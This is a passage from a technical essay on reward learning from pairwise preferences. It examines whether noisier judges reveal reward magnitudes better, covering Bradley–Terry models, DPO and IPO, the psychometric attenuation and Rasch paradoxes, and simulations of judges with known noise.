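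Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons of fragments are "less ambiguous" than noiseless ones, because Boltzmann noise reveals how much the fragments differ in reward. The size of these differences can determine which action is best. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2, and an agent must choose between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the other two. The coin toss is worth 0.6 on average, so the agent should take the middle outcome. If the best outcome is worth 10 instead, the coin toss is worth 5 on average and is the better choice. A perfect judge ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases.

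The last row of the table shows that a perfect judge can also reveal relative magnitudes by comparing gambles. As with the moving threshold described earlier, changing the question provides the information that noise would otherwise provide.

These theorems require unlimited data, in which every pair recurs often enough to reveal its exact choice probability. They also require the noise to follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise would not reveal magnitudes. The theorems do not establish how much a limited dataset reveals.

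### A reward that is a weighted sum of features

Most reward models compute each answer's score from a list of numerical features rather than learning a separate score for every answer. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of d features, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model becomes logistic regression on the difference in features between two answers. The weights have a direction (their sizes relative to one another) and a scale (their overall size).

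The direction alone fixes the ratio between any two reward gaps. If x₁ and x₂ are the feature differences for two pairs and θ is the direction, the ratio of their gaps is (θ·x₁)/(θ·x₂), whatever the scale. For example, the direction could show that correcting a medical error is worth 50 times as much as correcting a spelling error. Only the scale remains unknown. It is a single number for the whole reward function, and developers can absorb it into the strength of the penalty τ.

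A perfect judge can reveal the direction through trade-offs. If the judge prefers an answer with 49 spelling errors to one with a medical error, but reverses that preference at 51, the medical error counts as much as about 50 spelling errors. The learner gets this magnitude from the point where the preference switches, not from any single pair, as long as the features add up in this way.

Hsu and Mazumdar (2024), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, calculated how many labels it takes to find the direction. They assume that the feature differences follow a standard normal distribution and that θ has length 1, so typical gaps are about 1 in size. The learner must find θ to within a distance ε (here an error in direction, not a flip rate). Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of labels is:

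| Judge | Labels needed | With d = 100 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| β below about 1 | d/(β²ε²) | 40,000 at β = 0.5 |
| β between about 1 and 1/ε | d/(βε²) | 10,000 at β = 1; 2,000 at β = 5 |
| β above about 1/ε | d/ε | 1,000 |

Only the ratios between the numbers in the last column are meaningful, because the formulas leave out the constants. An error of 0.1 is an angle of about 6 degrees, and a reward model with that error puts about 3% of random pairs in the wrong order.

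The number of labels needed never rises with β, so to this level of precision a sharper judge is never worse. The formulas follow from the information in each comparison. At small β, every label carries information proportional to β², as in the single-pair formula. At larger β, only near-ties are informative. They make up about 1/β of all pairs and each carries information proportional to β², so the average information per label grows like β.

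Above 1/ε, the judge's errors hardly matter. The main limit is that two directions a distance ε apart order only about ε/π of random pairs differently. The learner needs a number of such pairs proportional to d, so it needs about d/ε labels in all.

Hsu and Mazumdar give methods for all three ranges, and none of the methods uses β in its calculations. The learner needs only a rough idea of β to choose among them. Finding the direction is therefore much less sensitive to a wrong β than measuring a gap from error rates is.

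However, a learner benefits from a sharp judge only if it uses a suitable method. The simplest method averages the feature differences, each taken as winner minus loser. Once β exceeds 1, the guarantee for this method stays at about d/ε² labels however sharp the judge becomes. For judges between very noisy and perfect, Hsu and Mazumdar knew of no fast algorithm that provably needs as few labels as their formula allows.

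In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) found that a small neural network showed a similar advantage when differences between items were clear. They simulated 16 items and trained the network on comparisons generated from one of two reward functions. Both functions ranked the items in the same order, but the second spaced the scores evenly, which widened the smallest gaps. The network learned the order more accurately from the second, especially when there were few labels. The improvement was largest on the pairs whose scores were closest under the first function.

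### How near-ties reveal the scale

A developer may still need the scale, for example to compare a reward with a cost measured in other units. Suppose the learner has already learned the direction and must still estimate s, the factor that multiplies all its gaps. Let f be the probability density of the true reward gaps in the dataset, counting both positive and negative gaps.

1. A change of 1% in s changes a gap Δ by 1% of Δ. The single-pair information, β²p(1 − p), therefore becomes (βΔ)²p(1 − p) when the unknown is s, with a true value of 1.
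2. The average information per label is the integral of (βΔ)²p(1 − p)f(Δ) over all gaps.
3. Writing z for βΔ turns this into 1/β times the integral of z²σ(z)(1 − σ(z))f(z/β).
4. As β grows, f(z/β) approaches f(0), the density of near-ties. The rest of the integral is the variance of the standard logistic distribution, which is π²/3.

For large β, the information about scale per label is therefore roughly

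π²f(0)/(3β)

Across a dataset with near-ties, a sharper judge still reveals less about scale, but the information falls only in proportion to 1/β, rather than exponentially with β as it does on one pair with a fixed gap. The decline is slower because a sharp judge still makes informative errors on the closest pairs.

The next table compares two datasets. In the first, gaps follow a standard normal distribution, so many pairs are near-ties. In the second, the sizes of the gaps are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, so no pairs are near-ties. "Direction" is the Fisher information per label about each independent way the direction could be wrong, assuming the other features vary the same way in both datasets. "Scale" is the number of labels needed to estimate s to within 10%.

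| β | Errors, with near-ties | Direction, with near-ties | Scale, with near-ties | Direction, no near-ties | Scale, no near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.21 | 690 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.5 | 19% | 0.82 | 400 | 0.50 | 260 |
| 5 | 11% | 1.9 | 480 | 0.38 | 510 |
| 10 | 5% | 3.9 | 810 | 0.067 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 3% | 7.9 | 1,550 | 0.0009 | 360,000 |

When the comparisons include near-ties, estimating the scale takes only about twice as many labels from the judge at β = 10 as from the best judge in the table. On a single pair with a gap of 1, it took almost 100 times as many.

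The direction also takes far more labels than the scale, because it has d − 1 unknowns instead of one. With 100 features and near-ties, finding the direction to within 0.1 takes about 48,000 labels at β = 1 and about 5,300 at β = 5. By then, the learner also knows the scale to within about 1% at β = 1 and 3% at β = 5. The sharper judge therefore provides enough information about both with about a ninth of the labels. The single-pair result doesn't hold here, because a judge who is much less informative about the size of one wide gap is more informative about the reward function as a whole.

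Without near-ties, the noisier judge is again more informative. The judge at β = 20 gets every pair right but provides almost no information about the scale or the direction. It reveals little about the direction because many different directions would rank such widely separated pairs the same way. A judge at β = 2.5 provides over 500 times as much information about the direction as the judge at β = 20.

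Noise can therefore improve order as well as magnitude in this case. The sharper judge is still the better choice for learning only the order of the pairs in the dataset. But the reward model will also have to rank new answers, some of them close together, and that requires an accurate direction.

The choice of pairs thus matters more as judges become sharper. Pukdee and colleagues tested something similar by multiplying a simulated reward by different factors, which has the same effect on choice probabilities as changing β. They chose pairs to increase connectivity, their measure of how well the compared pairs constrain score differences on the test pairs. This improved accuracy when the factor was large, but when it was small, the labels were too noisy for a better choice of pairs to help.

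*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* gives two pieces of advice that conflict. It recommends comparing answers that are fairly close in reward, because its error bound for an estimated gap contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as the outcome becomes certain. It also recommends comparing answers to different prompts, and proves that, under certain assumptions, this increases the expected share of correct labels because the gaps tend to be wider. But with a sharp judge, wider gaps can give nearly perfect labels that carry little information about the reward function.

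### Why margins keep growing when labels are consistent

A neural reward model can be flexible enough to fit every label in its training set, which makes every margin (the winner's score minus the loser's) positive. The loss then has no minimum, just as it had none for the single pair with a 100–0 record.

Margins never reach infinity in training, because the gradient on each pair shrinks as its margin grows. For a pair with margin m, the gradient of the loss has size σ(−m), roughly e^(−m) when m is large. If the model can adjust each pair independently, the margin grows like the logarithm of training time. Starting from zero, it reaches 6.9 after 1,000 units of training and 9.2 after 10,000. A pair with a true gap of 0.2 gets the same margin as a pair with a true gap of 3.

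A penalty on large margins stops the growth, but then the penalty determines the size of the margins. If the training loss adds a term of (λ/2)m² for each pair, the margin settles at about 3.4 when λ is 0.01 and about 5.2 when λ is 0.001, regardless of the true gap.

Replacing the perfect judge with a noisier one doesn't solve this problem by itself. If each pair has one label, a model that can fit every label separately will also fit the judge's mistakes, giving each mislabeled pair a large margin in the wrong direction. The model can learn magnitude from these mistakes only if they conflict with other labels in a way it can't memorize. This happens when judges label the same pair repeatedly, or when similar pairs have to share parameters. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise note that without a separate signal of preference strength, ordinary preference training can learn strength only by generalizing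 between comparisons.

The margins of trained models can therefore be misleading as measures of preference. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets, using features from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The average margins ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, even a margin of 8.8 would mean the judge picks the worse answer about once in 6,600 comparisons. Yet the models agreed with the labels on only 74% to 82% of the pairs in a common test set.

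This language model's features consist of 4,096 numbers, enough for a linear model to fit most or all of 10,000 labels. The large margins probably come more from that flexibility and the training settings than from the strength of people's preferences. Margin size alone also didn't predict accuracy well. The model trained on the SHP dataset had the smallest average margin but was more accurate than two of the other three models. Its training pairs had the highest connectivity to the test set.

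### Deterministic preferences and the penalty for drifting

Runaway margins do the most damage in direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explained why. For two answers, the earlier formula for the best policy gives

log(π(A)/π(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + Δ/τ

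The penalty measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and, in effect, divides the reward gap by τ. But if the judge always prefers A, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite gap. The gap stays infinite when divided by any τ, so the best policy never produces B, however strong the penalty.

A small sample can make preferences look deterministic when they are not. If people prefer A 80% of the time, three votes are unanimous 52% of the time, and a single vote is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on DPO with three possible answers and one comparison of each pair. The first answer beat both others, and the second beat the third. DPO moved toward producing only the first answer at every penalty strength they tried. They also note that DPO pushes the probability of an answer that never wins toward zero. Such an answer is a group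 of one that fails Ford's condition, and this is likely to be common when there are many answers and few comparisons.

Training a separate reward model offers some accidental protection. Developers regularize it and stop training before the scores become very large, so the gaps between scores stay finite even though infinite gaps would fit the labels best. The KL penalty can still counterbalance finite rewards. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection, though developers can still stop its training early.

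Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. For each comparison, IPO pulls the policy toward a fixed change of 1/(2τ) in the log odds, instead of rewarding ever larger changes. Suppose the reference policy produces two answers equally often and the judge always prefers the first. IPO produces the first answer 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10. DPO would always produce it in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of these methods, still describes DPO as prone to overfitting and IPO's fixed target as the regularization DPO lacks. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same explanation for IPO's stability.

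*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If a policy starts out producing each answer 10% of the time and both fall to 1%, their ratio is unchanged, but all other answers rise from 80% to 98% of the output. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their method, IPO, which has infinitely many solutions when some answers never appear in a comparison.

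IPO also doesn't recover the magnitudes that a perfect judge's labels don't convey. It has the same target for every label, whether the winner corrects a typo or a dangerous error. If the policy can adjust each pair independently and the judge labels it many times, IPO converges to a change of (2p − 1)/(2τ) in the log odds, where p is the share of votes for A. For a perfect judge, 2p − 1 is 1 for every gap. For a judge with β = 1, it is 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.91 for a gap of 3. The judge's errors therefore still separate small gaps from large ones, though a threefold difference in the gap produces only about a twofold difference in the log-odds change.

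### When a noisier judge still helps

Three conditions have to hold together before a noisier judge teaches a reward model more about magnitude.

The first condition is a reward function flexible enough that the learner can't work out the size of a wide gap from what it knows about other pairs. A weighted sum of a few features fails this condition if the data contain enough trade-offs between them. A list of separate scores meets it unless comparisons with answers in between link the two ends of the gap. But a model that can memorize individual labels is too flexible, because it will learn the judge's errors as facts about particular pairs.

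The second condition is a shortage of near-ties. Developers can cause this shortage by discarding close pairs to get cleaner labels. With a sharp judge, those pairs carry most of the information about direction and scale. Keeping them, or generating answers of intermediate quality, may work better than hiring a noisier judge.

The third is a use for magnitude, which policy training has. Best-of-N selection has none, beyond what magnitudes contribute to ranking new answers correctly.

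All three conditions plausibly hold for rare, serious errors. An answer that recommends a lethal dose is far worse than any ordinary answer, few answers lie in between, and the size of the gap matters when an update fixes many small faults but introduces one such error. But a judge noisy enough to reveal the size of that gap must sometimes prefer the lethal answer. With a gap of 10, the most informative judge has β = 0.24, prefers the lethal answer 8% of the time, and picks the worse answer 44% of the time when the gap is 1.

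## Older evidence from test theory and the theory of measurement

Psychologists found the same problem in exam questions in the 1940s. An examiner who marks answers right or wrong gets one binary result per question, just as a reward model gets one from each comparison. Examiners want to know how far apart people are in ability as well as who is ahead. Several psychologists found that past a certain point, making questions more consistent could make a test a worse measure of ability.

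### Exam questions as judges

Item response theory, which models people's answers to individual questions, uses almost the same formula as Bradley–Terry. In *Some Latent Trait Models* (Birnbaum, 1968), the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

A question's difficulty is the level of ability at which a person has an even chance of answering it correctly. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability. Birnbaum multiplies a by 1.7, which brings the logistic curve to within 0.01 of the normal curve earlier psychologists used. Here a includes the 1.7.

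Discrimination corresponds to β, and the difference between ability and difficulty to the reward gap. A question with very high discrimination is like a near-perfect judge, because almost everyone whose ability is above its difficulty passes and almost everyone else fails.

Examiners can move the threshold each person has to clear by choosing questions of different difficulties, an advantage they have over developers who ask only which of two answers is better.

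### The attenuation paradox

Early test designers judged a test mainly by its reliability, the correlation between people's scores on two equivalent versions of it. Random error weakens, or "attenuates", a test's correlation with anything else, so removing error should improve the test's validity, which here means the correlation between scores and ability.

Harold Gulliksen showed in 1945 where this reasoning fails. Scores vary most when half of the people get zero and half get everything right. Gulliksen thought this result undesirable but noted that the test theory of the time gave no reason to reject it. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) recounts that he still advised designers to choose highly correlated questions, all of about 50% difficulty. Taken to the extreme, that advice produces the same split between zero and perfect scores.

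If a test has a hundred questions that are equally hard and perfectly discriminating, each person gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. The only possible scores are 0 and 100, so the other 99 questions add nothing to the first. The test is perfectly reliable, because an equivalent version would give everyone the same score, but it only divides people into two groups.

*Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items* (Tucker, 1946) calculates the correlation between score and ability for equally hard questions in a population whose ability is normally distributed. For a test of 100 questions, this correlation is highest when the correlation between questions is below 0.3. The table below reproduces this pattern with formulas from *A Theory of Test Scores* (Lord, 1952), for 100 questions, each of which half of the population can answer. In the table, β is discrimination, and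 ability is measured in standard deviations.

| Approximate β | Correct answers from a person one standard deviation above average | Correlation between two questions | Reliability | Correlation of score with ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.85 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.964 |
| 1.25 | 77% | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.973 |
| 1.7 | 84% | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.968 |
| 3.4 | 98% | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
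| No errors | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

Reliability rises all the way down the table, but the correlation with ability rises and then falls. The error-free test correlates less with ability than a test at β = 0.43, on which fairly able people get 40% of the questions wrong.

Tucker called the low item reliabilities that gave the best measurement "amazing", according to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* (1993). He still advised designers to err on the side of too much reliability. The formulas slightly support this advice, because halving the best β lowers the correlation with ability from 0.973 to 0.943, while doubling it lowers the correlation to 0.948.

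Jane Loevinger gave the paradox its name in 1954. She argued that the most basic concept of test theory should be a property that always improves a test as it increases, and that reliability does not always do so. The same objection applies to choosing annotators by how often they agree with one another. Agreement is the counterpart of reliability, since two perfect judges always agree just as two copies of the error-free exam always give the same scores.

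### How often the paradox matters in real tests

Frederic Lord replied in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954) that the effect was real but smaller and rarer than many people supposed. He first objected to how others had measured validity. An ordinary correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line. As questions become more discriminating, scores bunch near zero and 100, and the line relating score to ability bends. The correlation then falls, even if an examiner could correct the bend with a conversion table.

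Lord therefore recommended a correlation that allows for curved relationships. The paradox remained, but over a smaller range of cases. It must remain when the questions are error-free and equally difficult, because such a test has only two possible scores, and no conversion table can turn two scores into more than two estimates of ability. In that case the correlation stays at 0.80 even by this measure.

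*True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?* (Linacre, 1996) uses a simulation to separate the two parts of the effect. Linacre gave a 40-question test to 1,000 simulated groups of 114 people and varied how widely ability differed within each group. Spreading people further apart has the same effect as making the questions more discriminating, because only the product of discrimination and distance matters. The correlation between raw scores and ability began to fall once the standard deviation of ability exceeded 2, on a scale where β = 1. When Linacre converted the scores to estimates of ability, which stretches the scale near its ends, the correlation kept rising until the standard deviation reached 3 and then fell, so correcting the bend delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

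Lord's second argument was that real questions rarely discriminate well enough for the paradox to appear. In his 1952 monograph, he measured how well a question discriminates by its correlation with ability, treating the right-or-wrong answer as a cutoff on an underlying normal scale. If every question has a correlation of 0.707 and half the people answer it correctly, all scores are equally common. Above that value, scores start to cluster at the top and bottom of the range. Lord wrote that test designers rarely obtain correlations that high.

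Birnbaum reports data from five multiple-choice tests of 30 to 70 questions each, taken by 3,805 people. The average correlation between a question and the total score ranged from 0.44 to 0.55, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.1. In Tucker's setting, the best correlation is about 0.59 for a 100-question test and 0.66 for a 50-question test, so more discriminating questions would probably have improved the five tests.

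The paradox therefore appears only at the upper end of the scale, and most exam questions are below it. It gives a developer a reason to prefer a noisier judge only when the available judges are so precise, relative to the differences they are judging, that their answers are nearly certain.

Lord also thought that a test shouldn't be judged by a single validity figure, since it can measure some people well and others badly. He defined a test's discriminating power at a given ability as the rate at which the average score rises with ability there, divided by the standard deviation of scores among people with that ability. When the questions are equally good and equally hard, the reciprocal of this index is the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability, so the square of the index is the Fisher information of the whole test.

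This index needs the slope because a small spread in scores can be misleading. Scores are most consistent for the people about whom the test reveals least. In Lord's example, people five standard deviations below average score 0.3 on average, and people three below score 0.31. Their scores might have a standard error of only 0.2, but the averages differ by just 0.01, so the test can hardly tell the two groups apart. Linacre similarly notes that classical theory treats perfect scores as free of error, whereas item response theory gives the corresponding ability an infinite standard error. Item response theory would also give an infinite standard error to the reward gap behind a 100–0 record.

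### Spreading the difficulties

The usual remedy is to keep questions discriminating but vary their difficulty. Ten error-free questions of different difficulties divide people into 11 groups instead of two. If the difficulties split a normally distributed population into groups of equal size, the number of correct answers correlates 0.97 with ability. That is about as good as the best 100-question test in the table above.

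Noisy questions don't need to vary in difficulty as much as error-free ones do. Lord compared five 100-question tests whose questions had a β of about 0.85 but whose difficulties varied by different amounts. The test with no variation was the most discriminating for everyone within 2.5 standard deviations of the average, about 99% of people. On that test, a person two standard deviations above average gets about 84 questions right, and a person three above gets about 93. Their errors distinguish them even though every question is far too easy for both. If the questions were error-free and of average difficulty, both would score 100.

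Noise and varied difficulty thus serve the same purpose, but varied difficulty requires far fewer questions. In preference data, the counterpart of varied difficulty is the chain of intermediate answers described earlier.

The best question difficulty also depends on the decision. To award one scholarship among 100 candidates, an examiner must tell the two strongest apart. Lord therefore recommends questions that each of those two would answer correctly about half the time, rather than questions that only one or two percent of the candidates can answer. Best-of-N selection similarly calls for concentrating comparisons among the best answers.

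In *Resolving the attenuation paradox* (1994), Engelhard recommends varying the difficulties but also discarding both the least and the most discriminating questions, so that those left have similar discrimination. Critics found this hard to accept, because designers had long treated the most discriminating questions as their best. Birnbaum instead keeps such questions and estimates each one's discrimination separately. In the five tests in his data, discrimination varied at least five times as much as sampling error could explain, so the differences are real.

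### When high discrimination is a warning sign

Another reason to distrust very discriminating questions, unrelated to saturation, is that they may separate strong from weak candidates so well because they also measure something else that strong candidates tend to have. *Item discrimination* (Masters, 1988) gives three examples: opportunity to learn the material, opportunity to answer the question, and test-wiseness (skill at taking tests).

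Suppose ability and test-wiseness help equally on a question, with a β of 1 for each, and each extra unit of ability usually comes with half a unit of test-wiseness. The log odds of a correct answer then rise by about 1.5 for each unit of ability, so the question looks 50% more discriminating than it is. But if two people have the same ability, one with 2 more units of test-wiseness might answer correctly 88% of the time while the other does so half the time.

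Masters warns that weighting questions by their discrimination, as the best score in Birnbaum's model does, can make this problem worse. He gives an example with two questions that have a discrimination of 100 and two that have a discrimination of 1. The first two almost entirely determine how people rank, and the others only break ties. If the first two had high discrimination because of test-wiseness, the score would mostly measure test-wiseness.

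A judge of AI answers can seem perceptive for the same reason. If longer answers are usually better, a judge who likes length will agree with the true ranking more often than an equally perceptive judge who ignores length. A judge can therefore have a high estimated β without perceiving quality well.

### Error as a unit of distance

Exams raised the question of how much error is best. An older question is why errors should measure distance at all.

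Gustav Fechner tried to measure sensation in the 1850s by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. Suppose people notice a change in weight only when it exceeds 5%. Going from 100 to 200 grams then takes about 14 noticeable steps, and so does going from 200 to 400 grams. If every step counts as one unit of sensation, the two increases feel equally large, and sensation grows with the logarithm of weight. *Measurement and Mind* (2024) recounts Johannes von Kries's objection in 1882 that Fechner had assumed all noticeable steps are equal in sensation without showing it in his experiments.

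L. L. Thurstone extended the idea in 1927 to qualities with no physical scale, such as the seriousness of crimes or the quality of handwriting. In his law of comparative judgment, an object's perceived value varies from moment to moment along a normal curve. The law's simplest form measures distance in standard deviations of the difference between two perceived values. If people prefer A to B 69% of the time, A is half a unit better. At 84% it is one unit better, and at 98% it is two. The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with the logistic one. Both models derive their unit of distance from a judge's inconsistency, so neither can measure distances from the choices of a perfectly consistent judge.

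Louis Guttman's scale, from the 1940s, shows which patterns of answers remain when there are no errors. On a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who answers a hard question correctly also answers every easier one correctly, so a person who gets four questions right must have answered the four easiest. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, but only 11 fit the scale. According to a Council of Europe text, a single recording mistake can be enough to refute the scale.

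Data that fit a Guttman scale perfectly show only the order of people and questions. The ten error-free questions in the earlier example reached a correlation of 0.97 only because their difficulties matched a known ability distribution. An examiner who didn't know the distribution could move the difficulties closer together or further apart and still fit the same answers, as long as the order stayed the same.

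Georg Rasch's model, published in 1960, is Birnbaum's formula with the same discrimination for every question. Its estimates of ability and difficulty are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so the distances between them are meaningful within the model. If discrimination grows without limit, Rasch's model becomes Guttman's. Removing every error from the data reduces a scale of distances to a ranking, which is called the Rasch paradox because removing errors should improve measurement.

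*Measurement and Mind* cites Kubinger and Draxler (2007), who found that estimation of the Rasch model fails on ideal Guttman data because the estimates are no longer unique. Ford's condition describes the same failure for comparisons in which one group of answers never loses.

### Are the magnitudes real?

The psychologist Joel Michell thinks the paradox exposes a serious weakness in psychological measurement. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), he argues that if answers depended on ability alone, a correct answer would show only that ability is at least as great as difficulty. All information about how far apart the two are comes from the assumed distribution of errors, so psychometricians, he writes, "derive what they want most (measures) from what they know least". That distribution may reveal the structure of ability if ability is a quantity,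 but if ability has only an order, the distances the model produces are fictitious.

The assumed shape of the errors can have a very large effect, as the table below shows for three distributions. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the others but makes extreme errors far more common. The middle columns give gap sizes as multiples of the gap at which the judge picks the better answer 73% of the time.

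| Assumed errors | Gap if the judge is right 95% of the time | Gap if the judge is right 99.9% of the time | How often A beats C, if A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.7 | 5.0 | 89% |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 6.9 | 88% |
| Cauchy | 7.1 | 359 | 84% |

At a choice rate of 99.9%, the estimated gap is 5 under one assumption and 359 under another. This difference matters most for the rare, serious errors that developers most want a reward model to penalize correctly. Collecting more votes on the same pair can't settle the size of the gap, because each assumption can fit any single choice rate.

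But the last column shows that several pairs together can test the formula. If A and C are two steps apart, the three distributions predict different results when a judge compares A and C directly. Distinguishing 84% from 88% takes about 200 votes on that pair, if the learner already knows the other two rates exactly. Distinguishing 88% from 89% takes about 4,000. The test can therefore rule out very wrong error models with relatively few votes, but it requires repeated votes on the same pair, which most preference datasets lack.

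Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, defend item response theory in a similar way against an earlier version of Michell's argument. They agree that nobody can test the assumption of quantity by itself, because a model also assumes a particular error curve and a single underlying ability, and a poor fit doesn't show which assumption is wrong. But they point out that scientists always test hypotheses in combination, and that psychologists often reject these models because they fit badly. They do accept Michell's criticism of classical test theory, which assumes so little about individual answers that it is largely untestable.

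Michell answers that psychologists never question their assumption that what they measure is a quantity. He examined textbooks on item response theory and found that they attribute a model's poor fit to other assumptions. Test designers also discard questions that fit badly, which makes a good fit weaker evidence of a quantity. A model can also fit well when there is no quantity. Michell had earlier written attitude statements that had only an order, and people's responses to them still fitted a related error-free model almost perfectly.

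He proposes a more demanding test from the theory of conjoint measurement. Suppose Ann does at least as well on question 1 as Ben does on question 2, and Ben does at least as well on question 3 as Cal does on question 1. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, Ann must do at least as well on question 3 as Cal does on question 2. Adding the two conditions cancels Ben and question 1, so psychologists call the test "double cancellation". The test needs no assumption about whether errors are normal or logistic.

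A similar condition applies to comparisons. If A beats B at least as often as D beats E, and B beats C at least as often as E beats F, then A must beat C at least as often as D beats F. A learner could check whether a judge's choices meet this condition without knowing β or the error formula.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that such a test can fail even when ability is a quantity. A question might mislead very able people into looking for a complicated answer, making it harder than another question for them but easier for everyone else. Ability could still have a size, but success would no longer depend simply on the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. They consider double cancellation a useful check on some models, but not a requirement for all measurement. *Measurement and Mind* reports that when Kyngdon (2011) applied cancellation tests to reading data,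 the data satisfied them only under certain conditions. He concluded that a good fit may indicate only an order.

The dispute continued for another decade. Klaas Sijtsma (2012) denied that the Rasch model involves a genuine paradox, and he and Stephen Humphry (2013) stressed the need for a substantive theory of the attribute being measured. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, maintained that it does and that both men had misunderstood what conjoint measurement could contribute. He agreed that theories of the attribute matter but suggested that the attributes behind tests have a feature incompatible with being quantitative.

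The paradox arises because answers to a fixed yes-or-no question give evidence of distance only through graded errors, which become rarer as the distance grows. Physical measurement can also get evidence about magnitude from combining objects, and greater accuracy improves that evidence. For example, someone with an error-free balance can put two equal weights in one pan and find an object that balances them, which shows that the object weighs twice as much as either weight.

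This explanation doesn't answer Michell's objection that ability may not be a quantity. The objection is somewhat weaker for preferences than for exam scores, because the trade-offs and choices between gambles discussed earlier can reveal relative magnitudes without relying on errors. If the gaps inferred from a judge's errors matched those inferred from the same judge's choices between gambles, it would be harder to dismiss the error-based gaps as products of the error formula.

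### A simulation of the Rasch paradox

*Measurement and Mind* reports a simulation showing that a good fit to the Rasch model can prove little. The simulation started with perfect Guttman data for 1,000 people and 10 questions, then replaced a growing share of the answers with random ones, in steps of 5%. It repeated each step 100 times and used a standard statistical test to check whether the model fitted the data.

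The fit test rejected the model when up to about 35% of the answers were random, but from about 65% the model appeared to fit perfectly. As the share of random answers rose, reliability fell and the answers moved further from those predicted by the order of people and questions. The paper concludes that a good fit is no evidence that the underlying attribute has meaningful distances.

That conclusion is a sound warning about tests of fit, but the simulation does not show that graded noise is uninformative. The added answers were random regardless of the distance between ability and difficulty, so they could not restore information about that distance. Adding more of them also made people and questions look more alike, which left the statistical test with less to detect. If every answer is a coin toss, the data fit a Rasch model in which ability always equals difficulty.

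The same mistake is possible with preference data. Suppose someone reverses 27% of a perfect judge's verdicts at random. The better answer then wins 73% of the time in every pair, and a learner that assumes Bradley–Terry errors with β = 1 estimates every gap in quality as 1. Each pair fits the formula on its own, but three answers together do not. If A is better than B and B is better than C, two gaps of 1 imply that A should beat C 88% of the time, but A wins only 73% of the time.

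### Noise that engineers add on purpose

Engineers avoid Michell's difficulty when they use dither, the deliberate noise described earlier for one-bit measurements. Suppose a device reports 1 if a voltage is above 0.5 volts and 0 otherwise. Steady voltages of 0.1 and 0.3 volts both always produce 0. If engineers add noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 volts before each measurement, the device reports 1 on 10% of measurements at 0.1 volts and 30% at 0.3 volts, so the average report estimates the voltage. After 100 measurements at 0.3 volts, the standard error is about 0.05 volts.

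The amount of noise matters here too. If the noise ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1, a voltage of 0.3 never reaches the threshold and the device always outputs 0. Too much noise makes the average less sensitive to the voltage, so the engineer needs more measurements.

We can trust that the recovered voltage is real because the engineer chose the noise distribution and can check the result with a voltmeter. When a learner relies on a human judge, there is usually no chosen noise distribution and no independent measurement to check the result against.

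## Simulations with judges whose noise is known

Researchers who lack an independent measurement can simulate the judge. They choose the true reward, specify how the judge makes mistakes, and measure how close the learner comes to that reward. The idea that mistakes can help a learner entered reward-learning research largely through such simulations.

*1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) had already shown the same pattern in a related statistical problem. The task is to recover a table of hidden numbers, such as how much each viewer likes each film, from a thumbs up or thumbs down for some of the entries. Without noise, any table with the same signs fits the data equally well, even if the learner knows the overall size of the numbers. Noise that acts before the viewer responds works like the dither described earlier and lets the learner recover the table, provided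 that a few underlying factors explain most of it. In the paper's simulations, the error was high with very little noise and high again with a lot.

### Irrational behavior that reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a perfectly rational person is not the best source of information about rewards, contrary to what they expected. Their learner infers what an agent is trying to achieve by watching it act (inverse reinforcement learning), so it learns from demonstrations rather than comparisons.

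The simulations used 20 random decision problems. Each has ten states, and in every state the agent chooses between two actions with uncertain results. Leaving any of three particular states earns a reward, and each of these three rewards can take four values, so there are 64 possible reward functions. The learner observes 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior and uses Bayes' rule, with the correct model of how the agent plans, to update its belief about which reward function the agent has.

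A rational agent picks the actions with the greatest long-run reward. Chan and colleagues altered this rule in eight ways, each with an adjustable strength. One was Boltzmann noise, the equivalent of graded noise for choices among actions. The others were predictable biases, including optimism, the illusion of control, and several forms of short-sightedness.

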